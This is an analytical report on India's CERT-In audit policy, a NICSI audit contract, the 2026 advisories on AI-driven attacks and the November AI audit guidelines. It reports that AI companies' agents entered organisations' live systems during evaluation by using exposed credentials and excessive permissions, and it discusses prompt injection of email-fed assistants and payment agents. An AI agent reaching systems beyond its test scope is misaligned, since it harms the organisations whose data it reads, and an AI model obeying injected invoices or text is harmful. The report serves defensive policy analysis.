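CERT-In holds the auditee responsible for its own security even when it hires an auditor. The auditee's top management approves the audit programme and the fixes, and hears the main findings at a closing meeting. The organisation's annual report should give the frequency and broad scope of its audits without revealing any weaknesses. The auditee may bring in specialists, but it must run the process itself, from setting the scope to closing the findings, unless a regulator or the government has ordered otherwise. It should also carry out internal assessments continuously.

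For applications that are critical or have many users, CERT-In recommends audit contracts of two to three years, with audits at fixed intervals. A returning firm already knows the system and can follow up on its earlier findings. It may also become too comfortable with the client or keep missing the same problems. The contract should let a client that doubts the firm's credibility stop the audit and choose another firm.

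All four sanctions in the table above apply to auditors. AZB & Partners noted this and suggested that auditees could instead use contractual and other legal remedies against a bad auditor. Das warned that auditees that break the policy could also face regulatory action and even prosecution. The sanctions section offers little support for that, although an auditee that breaches the 2022 Directions can face penalties under them.

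### A government contract in 2026

NICSI (2026) wrote the policy into its terms nine months after CERT-In issued it. NICSI, a large state-owned company that buys IT services for public bodies, selected the Mumbai firm AAA Technologies to audit critical government applications. AAA disclosed the selection letter, dated 10 April, through the National Stock Exchange. The letter fixes the prices and terms for orders that NICSI may place until March 2029, with a possible two-year extension, but does not itself order any work.

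NICSI expected to have about 80 applications audited, plus or minus 50%. The tentative list includes the vaccination portal CoWIN, the document store DigiLocker and the census database. Auditors must follow CERT-In's policy and complete the 282-point checklist. They have 60 days for the first round, and another 60 days are allowed for repairs and re-checks. A medium-sized application needs at least one senior and two junior auditors, all on the firm's own payroll.

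The fee depends on a points formula. Each web, mobile or desktop interface counts for 3 points, each login module for 4, each separate programming interface for 0.04, each server for 0.25 and each kind of sensitive data for 1. NICSI gave an example with 5 interfaces, 3 login modules, 50 programming interfaces, 36 servers and 4 kinds of sensitive data. The letter gives the total as 40, but the points add up to 42. Both totals fall in the medium category, which runs from 25 to 50. A medium audit costs 1.35 million rupees before tax, a small one 20 per cent less and a large one 20 per cent more. AAA had agreed to match the lowest bidder's rates.

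Under NICSI's terms, an audit firm can lose 25 per cent of the value of the order if an attacker gets in through a flaw the firm missed during the audit. NICSI may also have a second firm check the results. The penalty is the same if the first firm missed an exploitable high-severity flaw, and 10 per cent if it missed a medium-severity one. These terms continue for three months after the final report. They give the auditor a financial reason to be thorough, which CERT-In's policy does not do directly.

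The payment schedule, however, conflicts with the policy that NICSI told its auditors to follow. The firm can claim 40 per cent of the fee after the first round, and the other 60 per cent only after the department has closed all the vulnerabilities and the firm has supplied a closure report. For a medium application, 810,000 rupees therefore depend on the kind of document that CERT-In said should not affect payment. If the department is slow with its repairs, the auditor could get most of its money sooner by passing a doubtful one. The penalties for missed flaws only partly reduce this temptation.

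### What the policy says about AI

The entry on AI system audits is a single sentence that calls for an evaluation of "security, ethical alignment, transparency, data integrity, and resilience to adversarial manipulation". CERT-In did not define these five subjects, describe any tests for them or set a standard for systems to meet.

An auditor of a bank's chat assistant might reasonably take "security" to include who can log in to the assistant's servers and which accounts the assistant can reach. The auditor might assess ethical alignment by checking whether the assistant treats customers fairly, and transparency by checking whether customers know they are talking to a machine. The auditor could assess data integrity by checking whether anyone had tampered with the documents the assistant relies on, and test for adversarial manipulation by trying prompt injection. Another auditor could choose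 quite different tests and still comply with the policy. The frameworks that CERT-In named for specific tasks concern web and mobile applications, cloud services and software development, so they offer little help in testing a model's behaviour.

A separate entry on the list covers audits of AIBOMs, which are inventories of the components of AI systems, and of similar inventories for ordinary software and quantum computing. Auditors should look for known vulnerabilities, licensing problems and supply-chain risks in the components. The policy does not require an AIBOM for an AI system audit, or the other way round.

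Neither type of audit is clearly compulsory. CERT-In says the audits on its list "may be carried out", but it also expects the yearly audit to cover "all aspects" of an organisation's information and communication technology, which surely includes a bank's AI assistant. It is unclear whether the auditor has to test the assistant on all five subjects or can test only the server it runs on.

The scoring rules also cause problems. An auditor might find that a loan model rejects too many applicants from certain districts. CVSS scores depend partly on how an attacker would reach the flaw and what access they would need, but this flaw involves no attacker, and the harm occurs when everyone uses the model as intended. The finding also has no CVE number and so no EPSS score. An auditor can at least estimate the severity of a prompt injection attack with CVSS, but a weakness in the bank's own assistant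 will usually lack a CVE number too.

The rules on changes fit retraining just as badly, and CERT-In did not mention retraining in the policy. If the bank retrains its fraud detector every month, the model file changes and its hash no longer matches the certificate, even though the code hasn't changed. Treating each retraining as a major change would mean twelve audits a year. If the bank treats retraining as a minor change, a certificate from January describes a model that the bank has replaced by February.

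A buyer can easily adopt the policy and leave AI out, as the scope in NICSI's letter shows. The scope covers source code, databases, networks, encryption keys and logs, but neither it nor the points formula includes AI models, training data or AIBOMs. Adding a chat assistant to one of the listed portals would raise the audit fee only if the extra interfaces, servers or sensitive data pushed the application into a higher size category.

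## April to October 2026: AI-assisted attacks and the call for continuous audits

In its 2025 audit policy, CERT-In expected an outside audit at least once a year. It issued four documents about AI and security between April and October 2026, and the second, the May blueprint, called for continuous audits.

Most of this material concerns defending ordinary systems against attackers who use AI, rather than auditing AI systems. A bank with no AI of its own still has to defend its payment service, because a criminal can use a model to search it for flaws. The bank needs an AI audit only if it runs something like a chat assistant or a fraud detector. CERT-In covered AI audits mainly in one chapter of the blueprint and briefly in the June guidelines for vendors.

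### The April advisory

On 26 April CERT-In published a high-severity advisory called *Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks*. According to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*, the agency warned that frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, could find software flaws, write code to exploit them and run multi-stage attacks with little human help. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the warning concerned models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which CERT-In thought could "lower the barrier to entry for malicious cyber actors".

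Faster attacks leave less time for repairs. If a skilled attacker needs three weeks to work out how to exploit a newly announced software flaw, a bank that installs updates every two weeks is fairly safe. If a model can do this in an afternoon, the same bank could be exposed for nearly two weeks. CERT-In therefore advised organisations to fix critical flaws within 24 hours, according to Outlook Business' *AI Cyber Risks Surge*.

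The advisory recommended "regular" audits, according to Lokmat Times' *CERT-In warns of rising AI-driven cyber threats amid ‘Mythos’ concerns* (2026). It did not yet change how often they should take place. Summaries of the advisory describe defensive measures, not audits of AI systems. *Frontier AI Risk Defence*, by the law firm Khaitan & Co on Mondaq, lists real-time monitoring, plans for handling several attacks at once, and staff exercises. CERT-In gave small firms simpler advice, such as using secure settings and installing updates promptly, and also addressed individuals.

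Khaitan & Co wrote that the advisory has less legal force than the 2022 Directions, but that CERT-In has previously asked organisations to show they were following relevant advisories. The firm gave no example. *Frontier AI and Cyber Risk* (Verma, 2026) argued that the advisory does not directly create liability but may influence what later counts as "reasonable security practice". On that view, a bank that takes a week to fix a critical flaw breaks no rule in the advisory, but may struggle to show after a breach that it took reasonable care.

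### The repair deadlines in the May blueprint

A month later, CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) replaced the single 24-hour figure with deadlines that depend on where the flaw is, how severe it is and whether attackers are already using it. "Crown-jewel" systems are the ones whose loss would harm an organisation most.

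| Type of flaw | Indicative deadline |
|---|---|
| Already exploited, on "internet-facing and crown-jewel systems" | Contain it immediately; patch, mitigate or remove the exposure within 12 hours where feasible |
| Critical and exposed to the outside | 1 day |
| Already exploited, on internal systems | 1 day, unless other safeguards are in place and documented |
| Critical, on high-value internal systems | 3 days |
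| High severity | 5 days, depending on risk |
| No patch available | Temporary measures until there is one |

The flaw on the bank's document server in the earlier example scored 6.5, which is medium severity, and the table has no deadline for medium flaws. Without the login requirement, the flaw would score 7.5 and the bank would have five days. But if criminals were already exploiting the flaw, the 12-hour limit could apply even at 6.5, because that limit doesn't depend on the score. Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws* noted that CERT-In wants organisations to use EPSS scores and lists of known exploited flaws, as well as severity, to decide what to fix first.

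Under CERT-In's wording, the bank could meet the 12-hour limit by disconnecting the document server from the internet, then install the patch two days later. Some summaries make the limit sound stricter. JSA's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026), for example, described it as a limit for containing and patching the flaw.

It is less clear which systems the limit covers. JSA read the phrase in the first row as internet-facing *or* crown-jewel systems, whereas CSO Online's *Indian CERT urges firms to contain exploited internet-facing flaws within 12 hours* (2026) took it to mean crown jewels that face the internet. A bank might have 400 machines in the first group and five in the second. CERT-In also didn't say when the 12 hours start, which could be at the first public report of attacks or when the bank learns that it has the flaw.

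None of these deadlines is binding. Khaitan & Co's *CERT-In's AI Cybersecurity Blueprint* (2026) pointed out that no statutory rule-making provision backs the blueprint, but advised readers to treat it as a sign of what regulators will expect.

### What "continuous audit" means

In the blueprint, CERT-In wrote that organisations can "no longer rely solely on periodic assessments". It called for "continuous cybersecurity audits and assessments" by empanelled auditors, in line with the 2025 audit policy. It did not define a continuous audit or say how often an auditor should visit. It also did not abolish the yearly audit, since it described periodic, compliance-driven approaches as "required" but possibly insufficient.

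The blueprint's chapter on testing lists penetration tests, simulated attacks, reviews of suppliers, tests of whether alerts work, rehearsals for restoring backups and independent audits. A bank following it might scan its servers every night and after each repair, hire testers to attempt a break-in after every large change, and check every few months that its alerts go off when they should. An outside auditor could then examine the records of this work as well as the systems.

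On this reading, a continuous audit is a steady programme of tests that includes independent audits but does not require the auditor to be present all year. The 2025 policy already directed auditees to assess themselves continuously, and the blueprint extended the idea to outside auditors.

The exact role of empanelled auditors is uncertain. CERT-In named them without qualification in the governance chapter, but wrote in the testing chapter that organisations "may" use them "where applicable". A stockbroker that already needs an empanelled auditor would presumably use one for this work too, while a private company with no audit duty could probably rely on its own staff for much of it.

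Continuous work is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 policy, which requires the auditor to send CERT-In information within five days of finishing an audit. A continuous audit never finishes, so the parties would have to divide the work into stages for the deadline to apply. Independence is a harder problem, because a firm that reviews the bank's alerts every day and then audits that review is checking its own work. CERT-In addressed neither point in the blueprint.

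### The blueprint's chapter on AI systems

Chapter 12 covers the AI systems that organisations themselves use, and divides the subject into 16 areas. An organisation should start with an inventory of its AI systems, including tools that staff have adopted without permission. Before deploying a new system, it should assess what data the system could expose and how much the organisation would depend on the supplier. It should also restrict what staff can upload to public chatbots.

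Several of CERT-In's measures address the weaknesses in the bank's email assistant described earlier. CERT-In advised organisations to check external text, limit what an AI system can do, and test it with hostile inputs. For AI agents, it recommended defined limits on their actions, continuous logs, and a way for people to override them or shut them down in an emergency. It also advised organisations to have people check AI outputs and to restrict critical actions that a system could take entirely by itself.

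The last of the 16 areas comes closest to an AI audit. It calls for assessments of three things:

- ordinary flaws in the software and infrastructure around the model;
- weaknesses specific to machine learning;
- the model's behaviour, including bias, fairness, robustness, unsafe outputs and whether its results can be explained.

This goes further than the 2025 policy, which had a single sentence on AI audits. The loan model that disfavours certain districts would clearly qualify for assessment. But each item is only a phrase in a table, and CERT-In again described no tests or pass marks.

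CERT-In suggested that organisations carry out the whole blueprint in 60 days. They would deal with urgent exposures in the first week, build the AI inventory between days 8 and 30, and test their AI systems against hostile inputs between days 31 and 60. An organisation that started on the day of publication would have finished by 24 July. This timetable seems optimistic for a large bank, which might need most of that time to find all its AI systems.

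### The June guidelines for vendors

A bank cannot patch software it has bought until the vendor supplies a patch. On 10 June, CERT-In issued guidelines for vendors, *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements for Original Equipment Manufacturers* (2026). Besides original equipment manufacturers, they address software companies, cloud providers and firms that run IT systems for others, whether Indian or foreign.

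Vendors should tell affected customers and CERT-In about critical and high-severity flaws as soon as they discover or confirm them. They then have an indicative time to produce a patch. For ordinary IT systems, this time depends on whether attackers could probably use AI to exploit the flaw or whether someone reported it through responsible disclosure (telling the vendor privately first).

| Severity | AI could probably exploit it | Reported through responsible disclosure |
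|---|---|---|
| Critical | Emergency release | 5 days |
| High | 7 days | 15 days |
| Medium | 14 days | 30 days |

Systems that control machinery, such as those in power stations, have longer deadlines, up to 90 days for some medium-severity flaws. The two columns overlap because a researcher can privately report a flaw that an AI model could also exploit. CERT-In gave no test for deciding which column applies, and a vendor short of time has an obvious reason to choose the one with the longer deadline.

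These times do not match the blueprint's. The bank has five days to address a high-severity flaw, but the vendor has seven or 15 days to write the patch. If both periods start on the same day, the patch may arrive two to ten days after the bank's deadline. The bank can still comply by using temporary measures, and CERT-In told vendors to supply instructions for these when a patch cannot be installed immediately.

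The guidelines also list five "deliverables" that vendors should keep ready:

1. **A current security assessment**, covering products in use, known flaws, patches and AI-related risks.
2. **A repair plan**, with the affected versions, the timetable and a way to undo a patch that causes trouble.
3. **A written commitment from senior management**, with named contacts for incidents.
4. **A continuous assessment report**, including the results of penetration tests, unresolved risks and an up-to-date list of software components.
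5. **Certification of secure development**, with evidence such as code reviews.

Customers and CERT-In may ask for more records, test the products themselves or hire outside auditors to do so. This could help a bank that buys its chat assistant from a vendor, since an auditor with only the buyer's access can learn a limited amount about the model. A cautious bank would still write these rights into its contract, because CERT-In called the document "guidelines / recommendations" and a vendor might refuse.

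For AI systems, the guidelines usefully add that vendors should provide a bill of materials for AI as well as for software and hardware, and should assess the risk of AI-enabled services by the sensitivity of the data, the system's autonomy, its connections and its possible impact. An email assistant that reads customers' messages and can send replies unaided would be high-risk on all four counts if it also had access to the payment system. But none of the five deliverables requires training data records or bias tests, so a vendor could prepare all five and still leave an AI auditor without important evidence.

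### Can organisations keep up?

CSO Online asked two analysts whether the blueprint's deadlines were realistic. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research thought 12 hours was enough to contain a flaw on a few exposed systems, but never enough to finish patching a large, fragmented network. He considered five days comfortable for most companies. He expected the three-day limit for critical internal flaws to cause the most trouble, especially in sectors such as banking and healthcare that cannot easily interrupt their systems.

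Apeksha Kaushik of Gartner said a more basic obstacle is that most organisations lack an up-to-date picture of what they own. A deadline will not help if nobody at the bank remembers that an old branch server runs the affected program. Both analysts considered temporary measures important. Gogia said these measures make the deadlines workable and "remove every excuse", because an organisation that cannot quickly isolate or monitor a system does not know its own exposure.

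This works well for a large bank. Small firms have the same problem as with the six-hour reporting rule, because the only person who can disconnect a server may be asleep for most of the 12 hours. CERT-In partly allowed for this by telling organisations to apply the blueprint according to their risks and maturity. Its website also lists a separate set of 15 defence controls for small and medium-sized businesses.

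A hurried patch can stop a payment service, just as an attack can. Patching quickly can also conflict with the 2025 audit policy, which requires an audit before a configuration change that affects sensitive data goes live. An auditor could hardly complete one within 12 hours. The blueprint mentions emergency repairs and exceptions, but CERT-In did not explain how they fit with that rule.

Gogia contrasted India's standing deadlines for whole categories of flaws with the practice of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which typically set a separate date for each flaw. That contrast has weakened. VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* reported that a CISA directive gives US federal agencies as little as three days to patch the most dangerous flaws, with deadlines that depend partly on whether a system faces the internet. CERT-In's shortest deadline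 is still much tighter, but CISA's is compulsory for the agencies it covers.

The cost of continuous audits is harder to judge, because the blueprint contains no estimate. As a rough guide, four audits a year would cost 5.4 million rupees at NICSI's contract price for a medium-sized application. Each audit could take up to 120 days, including repairs and re-checks, so full quarterly audits could overlap.

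Repeating the whole audit every few months would therefore be expensive and barely practical. Automated scans between full audits would cost much less but find less. CERT-In's principle of "proportional and risk-based implementation" points to a compromise in which organisations test their most important systems more often than the rest.

### October's intrusions and the planned review

On 15 October CERT-In issued an advisory, rated "critical", about AI agents that had already entered Indian networks, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026). Some AI companies had told CERT-In that their models and agents had reached the live systems of several Indian organisations "during research and evaluation activity". Business Standard reported that the agents had used exposed login details and excessive permissions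 to read business records, including personal data. Through its own searches, CERT-In also found criminals using AI agents to attack Indian companies for money.

None of the organisations that the AI companies' agents had entered knew about it until the companies reviewed their own activity and disclosed it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026). Under the 2022 Directions, the six-hour reporting period would have started only with that disclosure.

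The case supports CERT-In's argument for more frequent checks, because a password that an engineer accidentally publishes just after a yearly audit could stay exposed until the next one. Ordinary alerts may not help either, because someone who logs in with a real password looks like a legitimate user. Ganesh Iyer of the security company Trellix told Business Standard that companies buying AI-powered defences should ask for evidence that the products can detect misuse of valid login details. Trellix sells security products itself, but this is a sensible thing to ask of any seller.

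The intrusions also show why an AI audit cannot replace an ordinary security audit. The agents in the tests belonged to AI companies, so auditing the victims' own chat assistants would not have found the exposed passwords. Auditing the AI companies' test setups might have helped, by checking whether an agent could reach anything outside the test. Sunil Sharma of the security company Sophos recommended separating tests from live systems and giving each agent its own identity with only the access it needs.

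A week later, Business Standard's *Govt plans cyber audit as digital fault lines emerge amid security breaches* (2026) reported that the central government would probably hold a "review and audit meeting" soon to assess the damage from recent incidents. The meeting was likely to cover the AI agents, flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and compromised keys at eMudhra, an Indian company whose digital certificates help browsers check that a website is genuine. The article's unnamed sources described a high-level meeting, not a programme of inspections, so "cyber audit" in the headline overstates the plan.

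A senior official told the newspaper that security was very weak, especially among small and medium-sized businesses. Some credentials were stored in plain text, and most passwords were still the defaults. An auditor can find both problems without any knowledge of AI. CERT-In issued its AI audit guidelines 13 days after the article appeared. It is not confirmed whether the meeting had taken place by then or influenced the guidelines.

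## November 2026: which AI systems are covered, how risk is ranked and whether the guidelines bind

CERT-In issued its AI audit guidelines on 4 November 2026. They concern the AI systems that an organisation itself uses, whereas the October intrusions involved other companies' AI agents. The guidelines cover more organisations than the 2025 audit policy clearly did, but their legal basis seems weaker.

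### Who has to follow them

Business Standard reported that the guidelines apply to government and private organisations and to AI systems in every sector. The guidelines would cover, for example, a ministry's chat assistant, a hospital's X-ray reader and a bank's fraud detector.

Firms that use AI models built by others are also covered, because the report describes duties for companies "using AI systems in any form or manner". Including them makes sense because many weaknesses come from how the buyer sets up a model. A bank that rents a model for its chat assistant writes the assistant's instructions, chooses which documents it can read and decides whether it can send email. An audit of only the AI company would not cover these choices.

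The buyer can't supply all the evidence, though. Companies must make sure an auditor can trace training data, prompts and settings. The bank can keep records of its own prompts, but only the AI company knows what it trained the model on, and it may treat that as a trade secret. How the guidelines divide this work between buyer and seller is not confirmed.

Other documents suggest that responsibility is divided between the seller and the customer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) has separate audit instructions for organisations that only consume AI services, and makes them responsible for their own internal controls. This is an industry standard, not an Indian rule. But according to Narayanan and colleagues, under India's AI governance guidelines organisations should also check the outside datasets, pre-trained models, cloud providers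 and development partners they rely on. The bank should therefore check the model even though another company sold it.

If something goes wrong, the parties may still disagree about who pays. Five days before CERT-In's guidelines came out, the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, released a guide to AI liability. According to Business Standard's *Data Security Council unveils AI liability guide for Indian enterprises* (2026), the guide outlines how to allocate liability among the organisation using the AI, the developer and service providers. A bank would want to settle liability in the contract, along with its right to see the seller's audit evidence.

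The scope of "AI system" is less clear. A broad reading could include the spam filter in the bank's email and a free chatbot that one employee uses to polish letters, so a large bank might have hundreds of systems to rank. CERT-In's definition is not confirmed, and neither is whether the guidelines cover foreign companies. Narayanan and colleagues noted that the 2022 Directions can reach foreign firms that offer services in India, but the November guidelines may not follow the same rule.

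It is also uncertain whether every organisation that uses AI has to arrange an audit. Business Standard reports that organisations "must" classify their AI systems but "should" conduct audits, and that the 180-day logging rule applies to "all enterprises conducting AI security audits". This may mean a company has to classify its systems even if it never hires an auditor, or the difference may only reflect the reporter's choice of words.

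### The factors behind the four tiers

An AI system can be low, moderate, high or critical risk. Business Standard listed these factors:

- the severity of an AI-related security incident;
- how much the model or agent decides by itself;
- the sensitivity, scale and exposure of the data affected;
- whether anyone can reverse the damage to the data or recover it.

The first and third factors presumably refer to incidents that a system could plausibly cause, although the newspaper described them as properties of "the incident". An organisation needs to know a system's tier to plan its audit, so it cannot wait until something has gone wrong to rank the system.

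The last factor is also open to interpretation. Business Standard mentioned only the recovery of data. If CERT-In used the same wording, a payment that a bank cannot get back would not count under this factor, although it would still count towards severity. The comparison below uses a broader reading, based on whether anyone can undo the harm. Under that reading, deleting a customer file is reversible if the bank has a backup, but leaking the file is not.

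Suppose a company runs two AI systems. One summarises its weekly team meetings, and the other reads suppliers' invoices and pays them. This example and its rankings are invented.

| Factor | Meeting summariser | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A mistake confuses a few colleagues | The company loses money and suppliers go unpaid |
| Autonomy | It writes a draft, which an employee reads | It pays invoices up to 500,000 rupees without approval |
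| Sensitivity of data | Mostly routine discussion | Bank details and contract prices |
| Scale of data | 20 employees | 4,000 suppliers |
| Exposure | Only staff can give it input | Anyone can email it an invoice |
| Reversibility | Staff can correct a summary | Thieves may move the money before the bank can stop them |

The summariser would probably be low risk. The payment agent would be high or critical because it scores badly on every factor and the weaknesses reinforce one another. A fraudster can reach it by email, it can pay a false invoice without anyone's approval, and the company may not recover the money.

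CERT-In's advisory of 20 November 2026 is a reason to take this kind of system seriously outside banking too. CERT-In had received reports of unauthorised payments at technology companies that support government-linked payments and at platforms that pay vendors or partners. It advised organisations to verify the business records and authority behind a payment as well as the payment request. CERT-In did not say that the victims used AI agents to make payments, but an agent that trusted a falsified supplier record could pay the wrong account hundreds of times before an employee checked.

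The two systems could run on the same model. They differ in what the company lets each one do, so a change of use could move either into another tier. If the company lets the agent only prepare payments for an employee to approve, the agent has much less autonomy. If the directors start using the summariser for secret merger talks, a leak could do serious harm. A single tier for the whole company would be wrong for at least one of its systems, although Business Standard referred at one point to the "risk tier for companies".

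### Combining the factors

How CERT-In wants organisations to combine the factors into one tier has not been confirmed, and the method can change the result. Suppose the company scores the merger-talks summariser from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) on each row of the table, giving it 3 for severity, 1 for autonomy, 4 for sensitivity, 1 for scale, 1 for exposure and 4 for reversibility. The average is 14 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.3, which rounds to moderate, but the system would be critical if the worst score decided the tier.

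Averaging the scores can obscure one grave danger when a system's other features are harmless. Using the worst score catches that danger but would put a great many systems in the top tier, because almost any leak of personal data is irreversible. A sensible compromise would be to set the starting tier by severity and let the other factors move it up or down by one.

Who assigns the tier is also unconfirmed. If the organisation does it alone, it has a financial reason to choose a low one, much as the 2025 audit policy gives it a reason to call a software change minor. Having an auditor check the ranking before auditing the system would reduce that temptation. The ranking should also be repeated whenever the system gains a new tool or data source. Otherwise the summariser might keep its low tier after an engineer allows it to send email.

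### What the tier changes

Business Standard reported that CERT-In assigns a system's risk tier "on the basis of" the depth, frequency and independence of the audit, the documentation needed, the level of human oversight, and the requirements for monitoring, reporting and assurance. This wording is puzzling because it implies that a thorough audit would help to determine how risky the system is.

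The tier almost certainly determines how thorough the audit has to be, rather than the reverse. If the audit's thoroughness set the tier, an organisation could not rank a new system that nobody had audited yet, and the payment agent might even count as low risk because the company had examined it only briefly. The sentence also follows a list of factors that do describe risk. The original wording is not confirmed, but only the reversed reading would work in practice.

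In a light audit of the summariser, an employee might check who can open the summaries, try a few hostile inputs and write two pages on the results. For the payment agent, an outside team might spend several weeks trying to make it pay false invoices, and return after every large change. The company would also need to keep fuller records of the agent's design and decide which payments a person approves. These are examples of what "depth" and "frequency" could mean. No required number of audits per year has been confirmed for any tier.

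Business Standard reported that audits should cover all nine domains whatever the risk category, so the tier seems to affect only how closely an auditor examines each domain. For the summariser, the auditor might need only a paragraph for some domains. The newspaper also reported the six-hour reporting limit and the 180-day logging period without any exception for lower tiers, so it is unclear what the tier changes about "reporting". The word may refer to reports inside the organisation, such as how often its directors hear about the system.

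### Whether CERT-In can enforce them

The document does not specify its legal basis, a start date or a consequence for organisations that ignore it, according to Hindustan Times. The 2022 Directions, which CERT-In issued under section 70B(6) of the Information Technology Act, have all three, and the consequences can include a prison term.

The missing provision matters because CERT-In has two kinds of power. JSA (2026) cited sections 70B(4)(e) and 70B(6) as the sources of CERT-In's authority to issue directions, guidelines and other documents. Section 70B(4)(e) makes issuing guidelines and advisories one of CERT-In's functions. Section 70B(6) lets CERT-In demand information and give directions, and the Act's penalty applies only to people who fail to comply with that section. A document that CERT-In calls "guidelines", and that doesn't invoke section 70B(6), is therefore hard to treat as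 an order.

Narayanan and colleagues made a similar distinction, writing that CERT-In's advisories work as binding standards in practice when it issues them "as formal directions under statutory authority". Even the 2025 audit policy has a stronger claim to be binding than the November guidelines, because CERT-In issued it under section 70B, as the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva noted.

A private company that skips an AI audit therefore probably faces no penalty under the guidelines themselves. Some measures in the guidelines are still mandatory, because the 2022 Directions already require organisations to report attacks on AI systems and keep logs for 180 days.

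CERT-In could also give the guidelines more force without a new law. It could repeat some of their requirements in a direction under section 70B(6), as it did with incident reports in 2022. Or it could use the same provision to ask a particular bank for its list of AI systems, their tiers and its latest audit report. The bank would have to answer even if it had no duty to create those records. There is no confirmed plan for either step.

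### Regulators that already require audits

For many large organisations, the sector regulator matters more than CERT-In. Narayanan and colleagues report that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) requires banks to test all their critical systems periodically for vulnerabilities and to have testers try to break in. The insurance regulator requires similar tests every year and gives insurers a month to close high-risk gaps. An AI agent that can move customers' money would be hard to leave off a bank's list of critical systems.

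These rules require security tests, though, so a bank could satisfy them without checking its loan model for bias. The November guidelines would add bias checks only if RBI adopted them or its inspectors began asking about them. Neither step is confirmed.

A general CERT-In document has become part of a compulsory audit before. The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) tied CERT-In's 2025 policy to the cyber audits that the securities regulator, SEBI, requires of brokers.

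NSE could do the same with the AI audit guidelines. Its auditors must mark every item in their instructions as compliant, non-compliant or not applicable, and must justify each "not applicable". If the exchange added AI systems to those instructions, a broker could not leave a trading model out of the audit without explanation. Neither SEBI nor the exchange is confirmed to have done so.

Telecom companies may get AI rules of their own. Narayanan and colleagues explained that these companies already have to monitor their networks and undergo audits. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) reports that the telecom regulator TRAI published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecom systems on 30 October 2026. The draft would require risk-based policies, approval before a company uses an AI system, and reports of critical and high-severity incidents, according to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes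 AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). Comments were due by 27 November.

If TRAI adopts the draft, an operator could have to rank the same AI system under two sets of criteria. Reporting duties would also differ, because TRAI's proposal covers only the more serious incidents, while CERT-In asks for reports of all AI-related security incidents. An operator would be wise to build one process that meets the stricter rule in each case.

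Critical infrastructure rules may be the most direct route to a compulsory audit. A separate government body, the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre, oversees the security of systems whose failure could harm the country. Narayanan and colleagues wrote that where government bodies or critical sectors use AI, the centre's framework reinforces the expected AI safeguards with mandatory audits and monitoring. A power company's grid-control model could therefore need an audit even if CERT-In's guidelines don't require one. The auditor would still need a method, and the guidelines are an obvious source.

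### Contracts and data protection law

A contract can make a voluntary document compulsory for the people who sign it. The NICSI letter described earlier, which AAA Technologies disclosed in the filing AAATECH (2026), comes close to doing this. It tells the auditor to follow the 2025 audit policy and relevant standards, and its list of standards ends with "any other government issued guidelines/ regulations". The AI audit guidelines fit that description, even though CERT-In issued them seven months after the letter.

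However, the clause would be a weak basis for demanding an AI audit, because the standards in the list are alternatives and the agreed scope doesn't mention AI models. A buyer who wants the full AI audit should name the guidelines in the contract, state the system's risk tier, and allow enough time and money for the extra work.

Private buyers can also make AI audits a condition of purchase. If a bank does this when buying a chat assistant, the seller has to arrange an audit or lose the sale. The seller may then require an audit from the company that supplies its model. The guidelines could therefore affect firms that no regulator supervises.

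The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 requires organisations to protect personal data with "reasonable security safeguards", and the guidelines could be used as evidence of whether they did so. The penalty for failing to do so can reach 250 crore rupees (2.5 billion). Under the government's rules of November 2025, this duty does not start until May 2027.

The Act contains no checklist for AI systems. If the bank's email assistant leaked customers' messages, the Data Protection Board, which enforces the Act, would have to judge what safeguards were reasonable. It could ask why the bank had ignored CERT-In's published advice. Narayanan and colleagues wrote that organisations must be able to prove that their data controls work technically. An audit report would help them do that. Verma made a similar argument about the April advisory.

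The argument has limits, because a bank could skip the audit and still protect the assistant well by other means, or get a clean report and ignore a warning the following week. The Act also covers only personal data. If a payment agent sends company money to a thief without exposing anyone's details, the company may lose a large sum without having breached the Act.

The Act will require some organisations to carry out audits in any case. The government can designate an organisation as a "significant data fiduciary", for example because it handles a large amount of sensitive data. Narayanan and colleagues noted that such organisations must carry out periodic audits and assess how their data processing affects people. They could include their AI systems in these audits, although a data protection auditor might not test for prompt injection.

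### No relief for small firms

According to Hindustan Times, small firms and startups must meet the same requirements as large companies when their systems are high-risk or critical. That leaves open whether small firms get easier terms for low- and moderate-risk systems. CERT-In has treated small firms differently elsewhere, for example by publishing separate security controls for them.

The case for a uniform rule is that harm depends on the system, not on the size of the company behind it. A six-person startup can build a payment agent that serves 300 businesses, and a thief who takes control of it can steal from all of them. An exemption for small firms would also let a large company avoid an audit by buying its riskiest AI system from a small supplier. Small firms also seem to have weak security, judging by what the senior official told Business Standard in October.

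The main objection is cost. NICSI's contract price for auditing a small government application is 1.08 million rupees before tax. The contract doesn't cover AI models, so a full AI audit could cost more. A startup with yearly revenue of 10 million rupees would spend about 11 per cent of it on a single audit at NICSI's price, while a large bank could easily afford one. To avoid the expense, the startup might drop a useful product or persuade itself that the product is only moderate risk.

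The rule also does not fit well with the government's broader policy, which PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) describes as one that "prioritises innovation over restraint". A defender of the uniform rule could reply that it applies only to the two highest tiers, and that a startup's customers are unlikely to trust an untested payment agent.

Small firms may get some relief because the scale of the data counts towards the tier. An agent that handles 200 customers' records could rank lower than one that handles 20 million. This would not help a startup whose product is dangerous even with few users, such as a model that sets drug doses in one hospital. The government could subsidise audits for such firms or pay for shared test facilities, which would reduce their costs without lowering the standard. Neither measure is confirmed to be in the guidelines.

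## November 2026: what the audit must examine

Whatever an AI system's risk tier, the audit has to cover nine domains. Business Standard mentioned these subjects:

- accountability and governance
- the lifecycle of data
- the privacy and quality of data
- managing the risks of AI models
- fairness and bias
- explaining how an AI system reaches its results

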